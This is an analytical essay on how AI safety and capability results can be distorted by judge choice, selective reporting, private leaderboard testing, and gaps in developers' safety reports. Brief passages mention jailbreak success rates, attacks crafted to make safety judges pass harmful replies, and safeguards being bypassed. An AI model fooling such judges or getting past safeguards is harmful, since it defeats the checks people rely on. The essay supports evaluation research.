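Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that used two judges to score attacks on two Claude models. A judge that applied fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet. Changing the judge reversed which model looked safer, so a company selling either model could have picked the judge that favoured it.

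More recent judges also differ. *TrailBlazer* (2026) reports success rates of 85, 67 and 22 per cent against the same model under three AI judges, and attributes the gap to how each judge scores indirect or partial answers. The gap is partly a disagreement about what counts as harm, so a more accurate judge would not settle it. Testers would have to decide in advance whether a vague answer counts as harmful.

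*ShallowDefend* (2026) compares several judges' verdicts on individual replies and finds only moderate correlations between them, even between judges of the same style. It therefore reports results under more than one judge. Even if the judges agreed, they could be making the same mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become less reliable when the attack, the model or the type of request changes. A new attack may produce strange text that a judge mistakes for harmful help, which raises the attack's measured success rate even though the model gave away nothing dangerous. Attacks aimed at the judge can also make harmful replies pass as safe. A high success rate reported by a critic and a low one reported by a developer can therefore both result from judge errors.

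### False conclusions from machine-made labels

Social scientists now use language models to sort texts into categories. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong labels from these models change a study's conclusion. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a false conclusion, deliberately or by accident, because of how a researcher set up the model.

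They took 37 labelling tasks from published research and had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a machine-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction.

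The paper reports two quantities that are easy to confuse. Risk is the average rate of wrong conclusions across all combinations of model and prompt, and it applies to a researcher who picks one combination without looking at the results. It was about 31 per cent for the best models tested and about 50 per cent for the smallest. Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination gives a particular wrong answer, and it applies to a researcher who tries every combination and keeps the most convenient result. Such a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses with no true difference. Where there was a true difference, they could hide it in 98.1 per cent of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3 per cent.

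The feasibility figures are high largely because there are so many combinations to try. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, at least one would occur 99 per cent of the time. The real combinations are not independent, because they label the same texts, but the calculation shows that feasibility can exceed 90 per cent even without bad models. The 31 per cent risk is more troubling because it arises without any search through the combinations.

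Some of the errors are also marginal. The result based on human labels is itself an estimate, and a p-value of 0.04 from one set of labels and 0.06 from another counts as a contradiction. Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold, where the error rate approached 70 per cent. They were less common when differences were large, which is consistent with Gelman and Loken's argument about effect size.

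Careful prompting did little to reduce the risk. Prompt design accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21 per cent for the task and 8 per cent for the model's accuracy. Changing the prompt could still flip an individual result, but nobody could reliably identify a safe prompt in advance. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10 per cent, though a sample that small misses many real differences.

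A model judge that sorts replies into harmful and harmless does the same job as the models Baumann and colleagues studied, although their study did not cover safety tests. Asking whether a new model gives fewer harmful replies than its predecessor is like asking whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing statements than another's.

### OpenAI's 2024 trial under two analyses

A dispute over a real safety study shows how one such choice can affect a study's result. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that tested whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, helped people find information relevant to biological threats. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The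 experts who were given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone attempted five tasks, and specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI tested each measure on each task for each group, and no difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but added that the result was not conclusive and that the trial could detect only very large effects. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

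Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that the correction was unnecessary. In his view, the Bonferroni method is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis, whereas this trial had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking because the correction had made a worrying effect look like nothing, though he thought this was probably an accident.

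The correction certainly made real differences harder to detect. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and if OpenAI corrected for all of them, its threshold was 0.001 instead of 0.05. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations at 0.05, but only about a 25 per cent chance at 0.001. The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as they do when the same people complete all five tasks. OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, which is a reason not to choose a method designed mainly to prevent false alarms.

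OpenAI also had a defence. Its report lists accuracy as one of five measures, with no record that the team had chosen total accuracy as the main one beforehand. Readers therefore cannot know whether Marcus would have considered total accuracy the obvious test if only completeness, or only the students' scores, had risen. Dropping the correction after seeing which result would then become significant is the kind of data-dependent choice Gelman and Loken describe.

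Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that on all five tasks, more experts reached a score of eight with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coins all landing tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same experts did every task, so the GPT-4 group could lead on all five just because it happened to contain more capable people. He also suggests that GPT-4 may have made success four times as likely on one task, where four of 25 experts reached that score with it and one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in six.

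Neither analysis justifies a firm conclusion. The lack of a significant result does not set an upper limit on GPT-4's effect, so "at most" needed a confidence interval to support it. The uncorrected result is a reason to run a larger trial but does not establish a danger. Marcus asked for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, and researchers have since preregistered trials of AI assistance. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, added that even "mild uplift" might overstate the result, because the trial measured access to information and not the ability to create a threat.

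The details of the trial also do not suggest that OpenAI was trying to hide an effect. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which make an increase easier to detect, and gave the experts a model without refusals. It also published the average differences and the footnote that Marcus based his objection on.

The dispute was possible because OpenAI disclosed that another analysis would have changed the result. The experiments on analysts, prompts and judges show how much such choices can change a result, but they don't show that any developer or critic has exploited those choices in a published report. Baumann and colleagues warn that once a study is finished, it is almost impossible to tell an analysis chosen for its result from a legitimate one.

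## Statistical checks of the scores developers publish

Several groups have checked developers' published scores for signs of selective reporting, and their findings seem to conflict. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a few large companies had skewed the best-known leaderboard by testing many models privately and publishing the best. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, re-ran a science test and found that developers' reported scores agreed with its own. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found no significant evidence that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report their scores strategically.

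The groups examined different decisions, which explains most of the conflict between their findings. Before publishing a score, a developer chooses which version of the model to submit, which benchmarks to report and which rival models to compare it with. Every number can be accurate even if the developer made all those choices after seeing the results. The audits also deal with capability scores, which measure how well a model performs tasks. Outsiders can often repeat those tests but seldom a developer's internal safety tests.

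### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls each contest a battle. Its organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams and online players. The model gives each competitor a strength, π, and the probability that A beats B is

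π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

Beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. The published scores are on a logarithmic scale. Ignoring ties, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their battles, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51 per cent.

Singh and colleagues assembled records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They counted private tests using a much smaller set of about 5,800 battles, which they collected from the site between January and March 2025. Unreleased models appeared in these battles under code names. They attributed 27 of these models to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. They found 16 more from Meta on Arena's separate vision leaderboard, and none from any university. The organisers sent a private variant's score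 only to its developer, which could then drop the variant.

A developer in this position can publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from choosing among ten variants, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures must come from different assumptions, because more variants should bring a larger gain. According to the formula for the best of several scores, gaining 100 points from ten variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, while gaining 50 from 20 requires only about 27.

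The organisers, who had by then renamed the site LMArena, objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high.

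The two sides also disagree about what counts as inflation. In the simulation, the variants differ in true strength as well as in luck, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. LMArena considers that a benefit of the site. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that testing several variants is still unfair if only some developers do it. In another of their simulations, a weaker model family overtook a stronger one because its developer picked the best of several variants while the rival submitted only one.

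The researchers also tested multiple entries on the live site. In March 2025 they entered Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model twice under different names, without telling the organisers that the two were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. LMArena said so too, and complained that the researchers had left out the margins, which the current version of the paper includes. But a developer with two entries can exploit this noise by publishing only the better score. If the margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals, doing this with two identical copies would add about six points on average.

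Singh and colleagues then entered two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck. One pair of each kind shows that multiple entries can help, but is too small a sample to measure by how much. They also did not have the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they could not calculate how much Meta gained.

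Private testing also gives developers prompts from real users that they can train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of data. On the ArenaHard test, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons with a rival model, and the version trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. They reported this 26-point rise as a relative gain of up to 112 per cent, which sounds larger. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so the result does not apply directly to a leaderboard with human voters.

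### The parties' interests and the new rules

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, or at its research arm. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer battles than its rivals. LMArena also had an interest in defending the leaderboard's reputation and keeping the developers who supply its models. It replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

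Some of the dispute is about definitions. LMArena accused the researchers of putting open models' share at 8.8 per cent when the true figure was 40.9 per cent. In the current paper, fully open-source models account for 8.9 per cent of Arena's data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers may keep the training data private, account for another 29.7 per cent. Together they make up 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

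The sides also disagree about whether private testing was disclosed and open to all developers. LMArena points to a policy it published in March 2024 and says any developer could submit several variants. Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of university models that only some developers knew about private testing. But universities may have had fewer unreleased models to test.

LMArena later changed its rules. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, introduced a "provisional" label for cases in which more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site added a "preliminary" tag for any model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. The site, now called Arena, kept this tag in the policy it published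 on 30 April (Arena, 2026). That policy still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants at a time.

New votes only gradually reduce the upward bias that luck gives a winning score. If the organisers combine 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, 60 per cent of that bias remains, which would be six or seven points on LMArena's own estimate. The tag also doesn't show how many variants the developer tried.

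### The Llama 4 entry

After testing 27 private variants on Arena, Meta made public a model that took second place, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. That model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the version of Maverick that Meta released for download. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that "Meta should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for public review and added the downloadable version to the site. Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said on a podcast that the released version was not tuned for Arena, "so it's further down".

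*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft call this an admission of manipulation. LeCun described a team choosing the most flattering model for each test, which is selective reporting but not evidence that anyone invented a score. Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, but few readers would have understood from this that they could not download the model.

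The case is stronger evidence of selection than the number of private variants. Developers have ordinary reasons to test 27 versions of a model, including finding out which one users like. In this case, the organiser said that Meta's disclosure fell short of what it expected, and Meta's chief executive confirmed that the tuned model differed from the released one.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

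A reader who doesn't know how many variants a developer tried can still calculate how many it would take to explain away the model's lead, using a method from Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). They divide the lead over a rival by its standard error, then calculate the chance that the best of *k* variants would show a lead at least this large if none were truly better than the rival. The highest *k* that keeps this chance at or below 5 per cent is the number of variants the claim can survive.

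Picking the best of several variants raises the published score less when the variants' scores are correlated. Under the correlations that Yang and Chen consider, choosing among 27 related variants is equivalent to choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders cannot observe the correlation, so the method gives a range of answers and cannot show how many variants a developer tried.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models based on fixed tests. Of 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even if the developer had tried only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, so chance alone could explain most differences of one place. Such small leads are not a sign of selection, since neighbours in a crowded ranking are bound to have similar scores. Of the three remaining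 leads, one lost its support if the developer had tried three or more variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of about three standard errors kept its support after every correction they showed.

### Reported scores and repeat runs

Epoch AI checked whether an outsider who runs the same test gets the score the developer reported. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and chose each developer's best model among those it had results of its own for. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the seven models whose developers reported a score. For an eighth, Mistral Large, Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed, which was 2.7 points below Epoch's own.

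| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

No gap was significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer.

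Testing each model separately makes a small bias hard to find. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a developer's score would have to be more than 5 points too high to count as significant. Pooling the seven models gives a more sensitive test. The mean gap is about +1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.9 to +3.1. This is good evidence against routine inflation of five points. If every developer had inflated its score by one point, the pooled test would have detected it only about one time in six. The test could easily miss a bias as small as the luck that Xu and colleagues found in the top SWE-bench score.

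Six of the seven gaps are positive, which would happen by chance about one time in 16. The evidence for a small bias may be slightly stronger than the separate tests suggest. Epoch's standard errors are about as large as the choice of 198 questions alone would produce, and if the developers used the same questions, much of that error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Even a real gap of one point might not come from selection, because developers may use better prompts or settings for their own models than an outsider does.

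Because Epoch uses the same 198 questions, a variant that happens to suit them will suit them again when Epoch runs the test. If a developer had picked that variant from 20 because of its GPQA score, Epoch would confirm the score and have no way of knowing about the other 19.

Epoch has financial ties to the industry it audits. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and that the two organisations agreed to keep the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced a model with a high score on it. This is a reason for other groups to repeat the GPQA comparison, which they can do because Epoch published the figures and the method.

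Developers also choose the prompts and the models they compare theirs with. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning. It tests each model with many plausible instructions and finds that most developers had reported scores above the median result. Selecting the best prompts would produce this pattern, but so would using the instruction each model was designed for. The paper accepts that a developer may report the best prompt from development without meaning to mislead.

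*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developer copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports. Developers ran the rivals and their own model under the same set-up in only eight. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they cannot run a competitor's model. Copied scores may be accurate and still make a poor comparison, because the rival may have faced different prompts or had fewer attempts. Readers can allow for these differences only if the report identifies the copied scores.

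### Which benchmarks developers report

If developers reported only the benchmarks that flattered their models, or trained models specifically for them, those models should look more capable on reported benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Each AI model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

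score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The method can therefore compare models that took different tests.

The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They took nine such benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. They included one shared benchmark in both groups to put the estimates on the same scale, and repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

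On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two to three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain it, the researchers randomly divided the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each shared benchmark, and measured the gap each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22.

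Ho and colleagues do not report the power of this test, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If gaps from random groupings follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap would have had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant. The true gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The result is therefore evidence against very large distortions across the industry, but provides little information about modest ones.

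The design also counts a benchmark as "optimized-for" for every company if any one company reports it, which would dilute the effect of gaming by a single developer. The data include Epoch's own runs and scores from other outside sources, which can fill in results that a developer left out. This makes the data better for estimating capability but weaker for detecting selective reporting. Where a model had several results under different settings, the researchers used the highest.

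A significant gap would not have proved gaming either. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images. A company that concentrates on programming has good reason to train for it and to report it. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employed two of its five authors.

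### What hidden scores do to a ranking

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much damage selective reporting would do if it occurred. They first collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3 per cent of the possible combinations. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the missing tests developers ran but did not report.

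For the stress test, Lin and Lin therefore used an older and almost complete set of results, with 30 model configurations and 143 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench. They hid some of the scores and ranked the models by those that remained. Each score's weight in the random draw that decided which scores to keep was

e^(β*z*)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the score is above or below the average for that task. With β at zero, all scores are equally likely to survive. With β at 2, a score one standard deviation above average has about 7.4 times the weight of an average score, as if developers with poor results on a task usually kept quiet about them. A negative β favours low scores, as a critic might. The number of scores kept for each task stayed the same, so any extra damage came from which scores were missing.

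The table shows how many places a model moved, on average, from its position in the ranking based on all the scores.

| Share of scores kept | Random choice | Mostly high scores kept (β = 2) | Mostly low scores kept (β = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Hiding a quarter of the scores selectively damaged the rankings almost as much as hiding three-quarters at random. Selective hiding also made the rankings worse at predicting how models would do on tasks that Lin and Lin had set aside. With a quarter of the scores kept, the average correlation was 0.17 when scores were hidden at random, 0.11 when mostly high scores were kept, and 0.07 when mostly low scores were kept. The results of a simpler method that weighted every benchmark equally declined by similar amounts.

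Lin and Lin chose the strength of the selection themselves and state that they cannot identify how developers decide what to report, so their test measures how vulnerable rankings are to selection, not how often selection happens. The models came from only three old families, and each setting used three random draws. Missing results can also do harm when they are not selected by score. When Lin and Lin copied the pattern of missing results from real developers' reports onto BIG-bench, ignoring the scores, the average correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.08.

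### An accurate score from a selective process

Llama 4 Maverick appears in both the Arena dispute and Epoch's comparison. Meta's GPQA score for it was 2.8 points above Epoch's, the largest gap of the seven but within the margin of error. Its high Arena score came from a different, customised model. Whether someone finds a serious problem with Meta's reporting therefore depends on whether they check Arena or only GPQA.

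The same could happen with a developer that never misstated a number. Suppose it tests ten variants on 20 benchmarks, releases the variant with the best average, and reports only the 12 benchmarks on which that variant beats its rivals. Epoch could re-run all 12 tests and confirm every score. The method of Ho and colleagues would probably find nothing unless many developers did the same and the effect was large. The report would still make the model's lead look larger than it is.

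Detecting this kind of selection requires a record of the variants and benchmarks that the developer tried but did not publish. Developers have that record for their own tests, and Arena's organisers also have it for private tests on Arena. The organisers could therefore publish how many variants were tested for each entry and the difference between the entry's score in private testing and its score from fresh votes alone.

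## Reviews of what developers' safety reports leave out

Outsiders rarely see the full record of a developer's tests, so several groups have checked published safety reports against a list of what readers need to know. Such a review can show that a report leaves something out, but reviewers need other evidence, such as interviews or internal documents, to find out why.

### The STREAM checklist and three reports from 2025

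*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies helped develop it. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not red-teaming or trials with human participants. Its 28 criteria cover the threat behind each test, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's capabilities, the results, the human or other baseline, and the developer's interpretation. Scores reflect only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

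Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 on models that are now old. All three reviewers had helped to write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and then the whole group settled any disagreements. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

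| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Included for a shared virology test | Missing for that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human expert scores | Labelled confidence intervals |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human expert scores | Labelled confidence intervals |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Labelled confidence intervals | Human expert scores |

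Reed and colleagues found that eight of 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met by even the best report. Developers could therefore improve considerably by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

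Missing context can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, and this comparison showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

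On the same virology test, OpenAI reported 59 per cent for both o3 and its predecessor, o1, using a format in which the models picked one correct answer to each question. The test's creator, SecureBio, later ran a version in which the models had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI's format probably hid a real improvement, but there is no sign that OpenAI chose it for that reason.

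Reed and colleagues picked companies that were already among the most open about these tests, so their findings probably make reporting across the industry look better than it is. They warn that reasonable reviewers could score some items differently. They also have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

### A review of 186 release reports

In a much larger review, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, most by outside researchers. They looked for evaluations in seven areas: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3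 enough detail to interpret the result.

Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports an average score of 0.72 and outside evaluations an average of 2.62. The gap is real, but the method accounts for part of it. They scored each developer's report in all seven areas, giving a zero wherever it lacked an evaluation. They found the outside papers by searching for work on those areas and kept only peer-reviewed ones. An outside paper on bias therefore did not lose marks for ignoring energy use. The comparison shows that specialists describe their own subject more fully than developers do, a weaker finding than the two averages suggest.

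The scores also declined over time in some areas. Meta's score for reporting on bias fell from 3 with Llama 2 in 2023 to 1 with Llama 4 in 2025. Average scores for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, when the data include only four releases, to 0.18 among 11 releases in the third quarter of 2025. Meta did not follow this trend and still scored 3 on environmental costs for Llama 4.

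### "Not published" and "not tested"

A developer whose report lacks a result may never have run the test, or may have run it and kept the result private. It may also have shown the result to a government evaluator or published it somewhere the reviewers did not look. Only some of these omissions are selective reporting, and neither STREAM nor the larger review provides enough information to identify them.

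Reviewers with inside access can sometimes see what a safety report leaves out. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

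Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a missing result as a good one. METR found a small example in Anthropic's summary of its survey, which counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

Reuel and colleagues' interviews with model developers provide the most direct evidence of motive. One person at a for-profit developer said that bias gets reasonable attention but that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. A third said that most of the seven areas lack meaningful tests, which would leave gaps in a report even if no one hid anything. The interviews were anonymous, and Reuel and colleagues do not present them as representative. The interviews suggest that some omissions are deliberate, at least on social impact, but cannot show how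 many.

Outside testing can fill some of the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data.

### Testing before and after safeguards

A report can also mislead by giving results for only one stage of a model's development. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argued in a 2025 position paper that developers should publish dangerous-capability results from before and after adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers.

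Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions before its developer adds safeguards and 2 afterwards. If the developer publishes only the second figure, readers cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer the questions or the safeguards are stopping it. The difference would matter if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

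If the developer or a critic publishes only the figure from before safeguards, readers may think that any customer can get the answers, when the safeguards block nearly all of them. Readers also cannot tell this well-protected model from a badly protected one, which might answer 80 questions before safeguards and 60 after.

McCaslin and colleagues say that reporting only the results of tests with safeguards on is one form of selective disclosure, because it makes the model seem less dangerous than it would be once users find a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. STREAM therefore asks developers to state which safeguards were active during each test. A low score could also come from weak elicitation, where testers do too little to draw out what the model can do, so reports need to describe how hard the testers tried even when they tested the model before safeguards were added.

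### Results without a reason

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that developers' reports mostly fail to support their safety claims. He mainly objected that companies publish test scores, some of them high, and declare the model safe enough without explaining why the scores support that conclusion. The Gemini scores are an example. If a model matches or beats experts on six tests, readers need to know why its developer still considers the risk acceptable.

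Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole without fixed pass marks, because the science is young and experts disagree about how much each test should count. They also note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally and that Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark. They suggest that developers who rely on overall judgment could still explain it by publishing examples of results that would have raised the risk rating, without making them binding.

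In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the published argument for that conclusion weak. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

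### The dispute over research speed at Anthropic

The same subject led to a larger dispute later in 2026. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) states that this threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, with that of a private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied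 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold by then.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Readers could reasonably have assumed that doubling was some way off. Anthropic had also said privately that its estimate was probably too high, a caveat that would have supported its position. The public wording was a poor summary of the evidence, but the difference between the two versions does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead.

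On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews in their work with the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The table gives the main estimates. The last three rows use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

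| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Growth in index scores since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

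Someone could quote 1.1 from this table to play down the acceleration or 2.9 to sound an alarm, but METR published both figures. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and not everyone on its team agreed with the overall judgment. News summaries dropped some of the qualifications. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

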